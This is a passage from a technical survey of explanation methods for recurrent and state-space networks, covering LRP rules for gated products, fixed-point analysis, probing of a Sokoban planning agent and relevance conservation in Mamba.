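In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) ran the same explanation methods on convolutional and recurrent text classifiers. They shuffled the sentences of their test documents, joined them ten at a time, and had each network classify the resulting hybrids. An explanation counted as a hit if its highest-scoring word came from a document of the class the network predicted. This avoids asking people which words look important, which would measure how plausible an explanation seems to them.

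The table gives the percentage of hits for forum posts on 20 topics and for Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is similar to the LSTM but simpler.

| Method | Posts: convolutional | Posts: GRU | Posts: LSTM | Yelp: convolutional | Yelp: GRU | Yelp: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 79 | 45 | 25 | 68 | 61 | 67 |
| Gradient × input | 89 | 79 | 59 | 86 | 88 | 81 |
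| Integrated gradients | 89 | 81 | 60 | 87 | 84 | 85 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 89 | 82 | 79 | 86 | 92 | 91 |
| Omitting one word | 82 | 78 | 54 | 61 | 79 | 85 |
| Random word | 21 | 20 | 22 | 66 | 69 | 70 |

On the convolutional network, gradient × input and LRP perform equally well, as expected, because they are nearly the same calculation in a network with ReLU units. On the LSTM, gradient × input falls 20 points behind LRP for the forum posts and 10 points behind for the reviews. The size of the gradient, which doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the class, drops from 79% to almost chance.

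Poerner and colleagues suspected saturation and expected integrated gradients to fix it, but the method gained only one point on the LSTM for the forum posts. They suggest that averaging over 50 samples may have been too coarse. The tanh example above shows how this could happen. The smallest of 50 evenly spaced samples between 0 and 1 is 0.02, and even a first input that small saturates the state well before step 20. Nearly all of the change lies between 0 and 0.02, where the method takes no samples.

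For Yelp reviews, omitting single words does well on the LSTM but worse than chance on the convolutional network. A likely reason is that the convolutional network keeps only its strongest response to each pattern anywhere in the text. If a hybrid document contains several words of praise, removing one leaves others that produce almost the same maximum. However, architecture is not the whole explanation, because for the forum posts the method does better on the convolutional network than on the LSTM. Omitting seven words at a time instead of one raised the LSTM's score on those posts from 54% to 77%.

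A separate test used recurrent networks that predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. An explanation method was counted as correct if the word it ranked highest was the verb's subject. LIMSSE, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on random excerpts of up to six words, was among the best methods on the hybrid documents. But in sentences where the LSTM predicted correctly, LIMSSE found the subject only 67% of the time, compared with 86% for LRP and 66% for always choosing the last word before the verb. Excerpts of six words cannot reveal a dependence that the state carries over a longer distance.

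These figures come from one trained network per architecture and task, and a positive review may contain negative sentences, so small differences mean little. The LRP results also depend on Poerner and colleagues' choice to treat the gates as fixed weights. Still, the large drop for gradient × input is good evidence that a method that works on convolutional networks may not work on an LSTM.

### Looking for readable cells

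The simplest way to examine the state is to plot one of its numbers as the network reads. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code. They found some memory cells with an obvious role. One was active inside quotation marks, another started each line high and decayed until the next line break, and others tracked comments or the depth of indentation.

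The quotation cell stayed on for up to about 230 characters, although training had cut off gradients after 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They also found several cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9. A forget gate controls how much of the old memory is kept at each step, so these cells can keep a value for a long time.

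These examples are memorable but not typical. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built a tool for searching the state more systematically. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool lists the cells whose activation stays above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then finds other passages in the corpus where many of the same cells are active. On text and biological sequences, Strobelt and colleagues report that single cells were rarely interpretable, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. In a network trained on chord sequences from songs, however, some cells switched on at the start of a common progression and off when it resolved.

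Groups of cells were more informative. In a language model with 650 cells per layer, selecting a noun phrase in the tool brought up almost only other noun phrases, suggesting that different cells are active for different types of phrase. Strobelt and colleagues say the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis, so they computed which cells were active for every labelled noun and verb phrase in a standard corpus. The two kinds of phrase formed largely separate groups.

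The network can store a quantity in a weighted combination of cells as easily as in a single cell, because the next update mixes all the cells through a matrix of weights. So there is no strong reason to expect each cell to represent one property. Donnelly and Roegiest found that information about sentiment was spread across many units, which is consistent with this.

### Finding the states where the network comes to rest

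*Fixed-point analysis* treats the state as a whole. Let F be the update, so that $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$. The analysis begins by looking for states that the update leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. A computer starts from states that the network visits on real text and adjusts them to minimise

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

where N is the number of units. A state $h^*$ with q close to zero is an approximate fixed point.

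The next step is to replace the update near $h^*$ with a linear one. If $\Delta h_t$ is the distance of the state from $h^*$, then

$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + K x_t$$

where J and K are tables of slopes. J describes how a small displacement of the state changes in one step, and K describes the immediate effect of an input.

Along certain directions, J simply multiplies a displacement by a constant. These constants are its *eigenvalues*. After k steps, a displacement along a direction with eigenvalue λ has changed by a factor of $\lambda^k$, and the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its size is

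$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

The first example above has one fixed point, at zero, with an eigenvalue of 0.9 and a τ of about 9.5 steps. The tanh example has three fixed points. At zero the eigenvalue is 2, so small displacements grow. At 0.96 and −0.96 the eigenvalue is about 0.17, so the state returns quickly after a small disturbance. The analysis therefore shows that this network stores the sign of its first input but not its size, which no score for that input could reveal.

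An eigenvalue very close to 1 means that a displacement persists. If a network has a line of fixed points with such an eigenvalue along the line, its state can stay anywhere on the line, and the state's position can store a running total. This arrangement is called a *line attractor*.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for a line attractor in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four architectures (LSTM, GRU, another gated network and a plain recurrent network) on each of three datasets. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions, far fewer than in an untrained network, accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state across 1,000 test reviews.

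If the line-attractor hypothesis is right, the fixed points should form a curve aligned with the weights that read out the answer, and the state should settle near the curve when input stops. Positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions, and the recurrence should preserve these pushes along the curve. All of these predictions held for roughly 500 fixed points. The slowest direction had a τ of about 1,000 words, and the next two had a τ of about 100. By the end of an average review, about 175 words, the slowest direction would keep about 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two about 17%.

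Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. They found nearly the same arrangement across architectures and datasets, though one plain recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation. Accuracy on the IMDB film reviews supports their conclusion, since a classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5%, better than all four recurrent networks. On Yelp, the gated networks scored 95.0% to 95.8% and the classifier scored 93.4%, so the gated networks probably learned more than counting there.

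The linear description is accurate to within about 10% for a single step. The errors accumulate over a whole review, and a linearised LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the task doesn't require much more than a linear update. The analysis identifies a mechanism that the network probably uses, but the linearised equations cannot replace the network.

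Counting also doesn't explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) trained a GRU on an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" affected only the next one. The line attractor appeared again, along with separate, faster-decaying directions for the two words. For tasks with more classes, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier findings that the resting states for N classes form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, so three classes give a triangle instead of a line.

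### Networks small enough to plot

A graph can show the whole update of a network with one or two units, so there is no need to search for fixed points. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used this to study how animals and people learn from rewards. They trained small GRUs to predict the choices of individual subjects in six tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward sometimes swap. For the animals, networks with one to four units predicted choices more accurately than over 30 established models.

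For one monkey, Ji-An and colleagues plotted how a two-unit network's state changed after each combination of choice and reward. When the monkey chose an option and got no reward, the value of that option in the network drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero as they had expected. This suggested a hypothesis that they could write down and test without the network. They added the drift to a standard learning model, which then beat versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the network.

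The plots certainly describe the network, but they describe the monkey only as far as the network reproduces its behavior. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject to outperform the simpler models. In one task, training them to copy a larger network fitted to many subjects reduced this to about 350. The networks that best predicted human choices had 5 to 20 units, which is too many to plot directly. *Setting up for failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) took a related approach, training recurrent networks to reproduce the errors that humans and animals make. The dynamics of these networks matched qualitative features of earlier recordings from macaque brains.

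### Plans in the hidden state

Other recent work examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. The network's architecture, called DRC, plays well after training on rewards alone, with no built-in model of how moves change the board. It has three convolutional LSTM layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer's state is a stack of 32 grids, or *channels*, with one cell per square of the board.

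In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether the state contains a plan. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from activations. For each square, the probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which side the agent would next step onto it. The probes were far more accurate with the network's state than with the board alone. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the predictions improved with each extra round of computation, as they should if the network was refining a plan.

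A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the state changed the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probes' directions to the state to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. In the third layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when they changed the plan for its own path, and in 80.6% when they changed the plan for a box's path. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, where the probes' directions succeeded in 56.2% of cases and random directions in 31.5%.

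In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another trained network of the same design and read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 75. Many were active on exactly the squares from which a box or the agent would later move in one particular direction. The proportion of readable units is much higher than in the text models, perhaps because convolution ties each cell to a square of the board.

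To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board. This ablation removes what the channel had carried through time but keeps its response to the present input. Ablating the 59 channels that held paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Ablating the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while ablating 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along probe directions, with success rates of 86.3% versus 82.5% for boxes and 53.2% versus 20.7% for the agent. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

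The network uses the same weights at every step, so one set of weights can explain how a plan grows. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a path and erase it. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The researchers found similar weights in four other trained networks. Their account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no label and ablating the channels outside the plan also does some damage.

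## How should credit be divided when one signal gates another?

Most of the recurrent networks described so far use gates, which multiply signals. LRP's rules for weighted sums do not cover this multiplication, so applying LRP to these networks requires choosing an extra rule for products. Several such rules conserve relevance equally well but give very different scores.

### The products inside an LSTM

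An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from one step to the next, a memory c (the *cell state*) and an output h. At each step it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t \\
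h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The last two lines contain three products of a gate and a signal.

| Product | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ | Forget gate | Old memory |
| $i_t \odot z_t$ | Input gate | New content |
| $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | Output gate | Current memory after tanh |

Each gate depends on the same word $x_t$ and previous output $h_{t-1}$ as the new content does. A word can therefore affect the result by supplying content or by changing how much content from other words gets through.

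Suppose one entry of the old memory is 2 and its forget gate is 0.5, so their product is 1. Gradient × input gives each factor a score of 1, which counts the output twice and breaks conservation, as it does for any product of two values. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* used the gradient at these products in its version of LRP, and the results on LSTMs were poor. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) considers that comparison inconclusive, because LRP is supposed to conserve relevance at every step and this version does not.

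### Four rules that conserve relevance

Let g be the value of the gate, s the value of the signal and R the relevance of their product. The table lists the four rules that Arras and colleagues compared, with two examples for each. The gate is 0.5 in both examples. In the first, the signal is 2 and R is 1. In the second, the signal is −0.6 and R is −0.3. Each pair of scores lists the gate's first and the signal's second.

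| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Signal of 2 | Signal of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and −0.3 |
| Equal halves | $0.5\,R$ | $0.5\,R$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.15 and −0.15 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.5 and −1.8 |
| Proportional, absolute values | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.14 and −0.16 |

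The signal-take-all rule comes from *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017). The equal-halves rule comes from *RUDDER* (2018), a reinforcement learning method, and researchers later applied it to the state-space model Mamba.

The proportional rules copy the epsilon rule, but they divide by a sum that the network never computes. When the gate and the signal nearly cancel in that sum, the scores become very large, as in the second example. The rules also give a gate more credit the less it changes the signal. A gate of 1 leaves its signal unchanged, yet it would receive 91% of the relevance if the signal were 0.1.

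The reasoning behind signal-take-all is that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself. The gate still affects the scores, because its value helps determine how much relevance reaches the product from above. Suppose the new memory is the sum of 1 from the old memory (2 times a gate of 0.5) and 0.4 of new content, and that its relevance equals its value, 1.4. The old memory then receives a relevance of 1. With a gate of 0.25, it would receive 0.5. In effect, signal-take-all treats the gate as a weight whose value changes at each step, as Poerner and colleagues did in their comparison of architectures.

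### The argument from a Taylor expansion

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, also derived signal-take-all mathematically. Their argument uses *deep Taylor decomposition*, the theory behind the straight-line approximations that justify many LRP rules for convolutional networks. Let u be the weighted sum inside the gate and v the weighted sum inside the signal. They model the relevance of the product as

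$$\hat R(u, v) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(u)\,\tanh(v)\,k$$

where k is a constant that makes the model agree with the actual relevance at the current input. The reference point $(\tilde u, \tilde v)$ has to be a *root*, a point where this relevance is zero. Around it, the first-order approximation is

$$\hat R(u,v) \approx \underbrace{\mathrm{sigmoid}'(\tilde u)\tanh(\tilde v)\,k\,(u-\tilde u)}_{\text{gate}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{sigmoid}(\tilde u)\tanh'(\tilde v)\,k\,(v-\tilde v)}_{\text{signal}}$$

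The sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root has $\tilde v = 0$. Since tanh(0) is zero, the gate's term is also zero. The nearest root has $\tilde u = u$, so the signal's term is sigmoid(u) · v · k.

This matches the full relevance only if v equals tanh(v). For v = 0.1 the two differ by about 0.3%, but for v = 2 the signal's term is more than twice the relevance available, since tanh(2) is about 0.96. If the network uses the identity or a ReLU in place of tanh, the match is exact. If the signal passes through a sigmoid, the product has no root, so the argument no longer singles out the signal. Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule for that case.

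The derivation gives signal-take-all less support than it appears to. For ReLU networks, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) proves that the method gives much the same result as gradient × input if the reference points stay constant for small changes in a layer's input. It also proves that if the reference points may move with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. The gate's reference point does move with the input, because it copies u. So signal-take-all follows from one natural choice of reference point, but the theory does not show that this choice is right for a particular network.

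### Relevance over many steps

The rule for products also determines how far back relevance can travel. Take a single memory cell, write $a_t = i_t z_t$ for what it gains at step t, and let its final relevance be $k\,c_T$. With signal-take-all at the products and the epsilon rule (with ε at zero) at the sums, the gain from n steps earlier receives

$$R(a_{T-n}) = k\,\Big(\prod_{m=0}^{n-1} f_{T-m}\Big)\,a_{T-n}$$

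The relevance of an old input shrinks with the product of all the forget gates since then. If every gate is 0.9, relevance fades as quickly as in the earlier decay example, and if every gate is 0.99, 37% remains after 100 steps. This shrinkage is accurate because the same product scales the old input's contribution to the memory. Arras and colleagues simplify here by assuming that new content depends only on the current input. In a standard LSTM, new content also depends on the previous output, so relevance can reach earlier inputs through that output too.

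The formula assigns no credit for forgetting. Suppose words of praise have built up a memory of 5, and the word "but" then lowers the forget gate to 0.1. The praise keeps a tenth of its contribution, and its scores fall accordingly. "But" has removed 4.5 from the memory, perhaps the largest change in the whole review, yet it receives no credit for this under signal-take-all.

The GRU raises the same problem in a slightly different form. It has no separate memory, and one gate g decides both how much of the old state to keep and how much new content to add:

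$$h_t = (1-g_t)\odot h_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde h_t, \qquad \tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + r_t \odot (U h_{t-1}) + b\big)$$

A second gate r controls how much the old state contributes to the new content. Suppose the old state is 0.8, the new content is −0.4 and g is 0.25. The new state is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the new state's relevance is also 0.5, signal-take-all assigns 0.6 to the old state and −0.1 to the new content, then divides the −0.1 between the input and the old state. It assigns nothing to g, although raising g by 0.1 would lower the new state by 0.12.

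In *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this division to explain networks that predict interactions, such as those between members of a social network. Such a network keeps a memory for each member and updates it with a GRU after each event. Liu and colleagues traced predictions back through these updates to score past events. They then solved an optimisation problem to choose a small set of events whose scores should keep the prediction close to the original, and measured how much the prediction changed when the network received only those events. On nine datasets, their method preserved the prediction better than four existing methods. Those four hold the memories fixed and ignore how past events formed them, so the result is evidence for tracing relevance through the memory, but little evidence for any particular rule at the gates.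 On two datasets, tracing further back improved the explanations at first and then made them worse.

### Contextual decomposition

Another approach keeps track of which words opened a gate. *Contextual decomposition*, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*, starts from a chosen phrase and splits every state of an LSTM into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

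Here β is what the phrase contributes on its own, and γ is everything that involves other words. The method carries this split forward through the sentence, and the phrase's score is the part of the final output that comes from β.

To split a product, the method first has to split the gate and the signal. A sigmoid or tanh of a sum is not the sum of the separate sigmoids or tanhs, so Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the terms could arrive. For two terms, the first one's share is

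$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both terms are 1, each contributes 0.76 when added first and 0.20 when added second. Each term's share is the average of these, 0.48, and the two shares add up to tanh(2), about 0.96.

Multiplying out the product of the gate and the signal gives separate terms. Ignoring biases, suppose the gate is 0.5, of which the phrase contributes 0.3, and the signal is 2, of which the phrase contributes 1.5.

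| | Signal from the phrase (1.5) | Signal from other words (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate from the phrase (0.3) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Gate from other words (0.2) | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Only the 0.45 goes to β. The other 0.55 goes to γ, including the 0.15 of other words' content that the phrase let through. Murdoch and colleagues apply this split to the input and forget gates. They leave the output gate unsplit, as signal-take-all does, because splitting it did not improve their results.

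Scoring whole phrases lets us measure how words interact. The effect of combining "not" and "bad" is the score of "not bad" minus the separate scores of the two words. In an LSTM trained on film reviews, these differences clearly separated negations that turned a phrase positive from those that turned it negative. In "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

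Some of the evidence for the method is questionable. Murdoch and colleagues compared its word scores with the coefficients of a classifier that ignores word order, and found a correlation of 0.76 for the film reviews, against 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. Arras and colleagues object that an LSTM can use word order and context, so faithful scores need not match such a classifier's coefficients. The "favorite" example is questionable for the same reason, since a network may well treat the word as neutral after "used to be". The split is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions adds to the error from linearising the gates.

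### Removing words, adding and subtracting

Arras, Osman and colleagues tested the four rules on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network classifies 46.3% of sentences correctly. For the 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words, they scored each word with respect to the true class. They then removed up to three words, highest scores first, from the sentences the network had classified correctly, and measured the loss of accuracy. They scaled the results so that 0 corresponds to removing random words and 100 to removing the words whose individual occlusion most reduced the probability of the true class. The occlusion benchmark has an advantage because it ranks words by almost the same operation as the test uses.

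A separate test used arithmetic, where the right answer is known. Each LSTM received a sequence of random numbers, two of which were marked as relevant by being placed in a separate slot, and had to either add these two numbers or subtract the second from the first. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell and 17 adjustable constants. All of them solved the task almost perfectly, even on sequences longer than those in training. For addition, a good explanation should give scores that have a correlation of 1 with both numbers. For subtraction, the correlation should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

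| Method | Word removal | Addition: first, second | Subtraction: first, second | Relevance on the two numbers (subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| Equal halves | −3 | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| Proportional | 15 | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |
| Proportional, absolute values | −1 | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.01, −0.23 | 15% |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
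| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% |
| Occlusion (change in score) | 96 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |

Signal-take-all is the only rule for products that works in either test. In the subtraction task, both proportional rules put 15% of the relevance on the two numbers. Spreading relevance evenly would have done just as well, since the test sequences had 13 or 14 steps. All four rules conserve relevance at the products, so conserving relevance is not enough to make a rule work. In the 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues found that LRP was slightly worse at finding important words when it also redistributed the relevance of the biases, which made it conserve the total exactly.

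Contextual decomposition and occlusion did well on sentences and addition but failed on subtraction. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers, so the network must store which came first, and it uses its gates to do so. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the network was never trained on a sequence with only one relevant number. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its linearisation inaccurate.

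Saturation probably also explains why gradient × input passes. A gate near 0 or 1 lies on a flat part of the sigmoid, so almost no gradient reaches the inputs through it, and the double counting disappears. In effect, gradient × input ignores the gates, as signal-take-all does. Gradient × input did less well on the sentences, scoring 66 against 97.

The arithmetic tasks favour rules that ignore gates, because a network with one memory cell has to carry the numbers in the signal. When Arras and colleagues gave the LSTM more memory cells, signal-take-all did worse. They suspect the larger networks also used gates to store the values of the numbers.

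### Simplifying the LSTM

One response is to change the network so that it is easier to explain. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose several such LSTMs, including this one:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_z x_t + b_z) \\
i_t &= \mathrm{sigmoid}(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= a' \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

where a and a′ are fixed constants. The forget gate is gone, so old contributions no longer shrink. New content is always positive, so contributions to the memory cannot cancel, and a negative bias keeps the memory from drifting upwards. The current input enters only through the new content, while the input gate depends only on the network's previous output. Another version keeps an output gate. The simplest has no gates at all and just adds new content to the memory, which removes the problem of products entirely.

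Arras and colleagues expect these networks to solve many of the same problems, though perhaps with more memory cells. But a memory that can only grow cannot record that something has ended, so no single cell could switch off at a closing quotation mark, as one did in the networks of Karpathy and colleagues. The explanation also applies only to the new network, not to one that someone has already trained. Class activation mapping had the same limitation because it required a modified image classifier.

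### When the gate carries the information

The same chapter contains a task on which signal-take-all fails. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, but a coin is worth something only if the agent has already picked up the Moneybag. The agent receives all its reward at the end. Arras and colleagues trained the simplified LSTM above to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions, then used LRP to find which events were responsible for the reward.

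With signal-take-all, the coins received relevance and the Moneybag received none. With equal halves or the proportional rule, the Moneybag and the actions that led to it received relevance too. The network had learned to count coins through the new content and to open the input gate once the agent had the Moneybag, so the Moneybag affected the prediction through the gate. The evidence consists of plots for individual sequences, and some relevance got stuck inside the LSTM when it passed through the gates. But signal-take-all omits the Moneybag because the rule gives gates no relevance.

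In a simplified version, the agent picks up the Moneybag and then two coins, each worth 1. The gate is 0 before the Moneybag and 1 after it, so the predicted reward is 2.

| Event | Signal-take-all | Equal halves | Loss of reward if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moneybag | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First coin | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second coin | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 |

No rule that conserves relevance can match the last column, because the losses add up to twice the reward. Equal halves at least gets their proportions right, while signal-take-all gives nothing to the event whose removal causes the largest loss. Contextual decomposition would also give the Moneybag little credit on its own, because it counts content from the coins as an interaction when that content passes through a gate the Moneybag opened. The method could recover the effect by scoring the Moneybag and a coin together.

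The Taylor argument does not apply to this network, because its new content passes through a sigmoid. The more general reason signal-take-all failed is that it assumes gates carry no information of their own, and here the gate carried the most important fact in the sequence. So choosing a rule for products means adopting a hypothesis about what the gates do. The equal-halves rule also makes an assumption, and on the sentiment network it identified important words no better than chance.

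A researcher can test such a hypothesis before relying on the scores, for example by holding each gate at its average value over many inputs and running the network again. If the predictions hardly change, the gates act much like fixed weights and signal-take-all leaves out little. In the Moneybag network, the prediction would no longer depend properly on whether the agent had the Moneybag, which would show that the gate needs a share of the credit. The answer can differ between networks that use the same equations. Arras and colleagues applied signal-take-all to 213 phrases like "not good" that the sentiment LSTM had classified as negative. On average, the negation received a relevance of 2.5 towards that class and the positive word −1.4. Signal-take-all assigns no relevance through the gates, so that network must have handled at least part of the negation as content.

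## Do the methods carry over to gated state-space models and hybrids?

Gates have returned to language models in *state-space models*, recurrent networks that update their state linearly at each step. The main alternative is the *transformer*, whose *attention* layers compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one. The computation needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model keeps a state of fixed size instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

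### What "selective" means

In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, each state-space layer computes

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ represents the current token, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $y_t$ is the output. In earlier state-space models the coefficients stayed fixed once training ended. Unrolling the update then gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C \bar A^{\,t-s} \bar B\, x_s$$

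which is a convolution with one very long filter. Gradient × input explains such a layer exactly, because every multiplier in it is a fixed weight.

Mamba computes the coefficients from the current token, and this is what "selective" means. Most of the work falls to a positive number called the *step size*, Δ. With A as a negative constant learned in training,

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(w x_t + b), \qquad \bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(u) = \ln(1 + e^u)$$

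A large step size overwrites the state with the current token, and a small one lets the old state persist. The simplest case makes the connection with older networks plain. If the state is a single number, A is −1 and the input coefficient before conversion is 1, then $\bar B_t = 1 - \exp(-\Delta_t)$ and the update becomes

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w x_t + b)$$

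This is a simpler form of the GRU's update, since neither the gate nor the new content depends on the old state. The step size is therefore a gate, and it raises the same problem of assigning credit as the gates of an LSTM.

Mamba also has a gate outside the recurrence. It multiplies the layer's output by SiLU(Wx), where SiLU(v) = v · sigmoid(v). Unlike a sigmoid, SiLU has no upper limit and is zero when its input is zero.

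Many released models are *hybrids* that mix recurrent layers of this sort with attention. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, mention Jamba, RecurrentGemma and Zamba, all from 2024. An attention layer multiplies each token's content by a weight that it also computes from the input, so explaining a hybrid requires a rule for that product as well as for Mamba's gates.

### Three places where conservation fails

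In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) began with gradient × input, traced relevance backwards through a Mamba block and found three operations that changed the total relevance. In the table, f is the output under study, σ is the sigmoid function, and $\theta_t$ stands for the coefficients $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_{t-1}$.

| Operation | Extra relevance under gradient × input | Fix |
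|---|---|---|
| SiLU, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$ | $\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2$ | Treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant |
| State update | $\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t}\Big(\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial x_t}x_t + \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}h_{t-1}\Big)$ | Treat the coefficients as constants |
| Output gate, $y = z_A z_B$ | $\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y$ | Treat half of the product as a constant |

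Gradient × input can give a score the wrong sign at the SiLU. For an input of −2, the SiLU outputs −0.24 but has a slope of −0.09, so the score is +0.18. Treating the factor σ(x) as a constant gives −0.24, which equals the output.

Suppose the single-number version of the state update above has w = 1 and b = 0, the old state is 2, and the new token is 1. The gate is 0.73, so the new state is 0.27 × 2 + 0.73 × 1 = 1.27. Gradient × input gives the old state 0.54 and the token 0.53, a total of 1.07. This is 0.20 less than the new state because the gradient includes the token's effect on the gate, and a slightly larger token would also have erased slightly more of the old state. If the gate is held constant, the token gets 0.73 and the total matches the new state.

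However, neither score matches the effect of ablating the token. Setting the token to zero lowers the gate to 0.5 and the new state to 1, a drop of only 0.27. The token added 0.73 to the state but also erased 0.46 that would otherwise have remained, and the corrected rule counts only the addition.

The two factors multiplied at the output gate depend on the same input, and each is locally linear in it once the other two fixes are in place. Gradient × input therefore counts their product twice. Treating half of the product as a constant halves the gradient, so the gate and the signal each receive half the relevance. This is the equal-halves rule that performed so badly on LSTMs.

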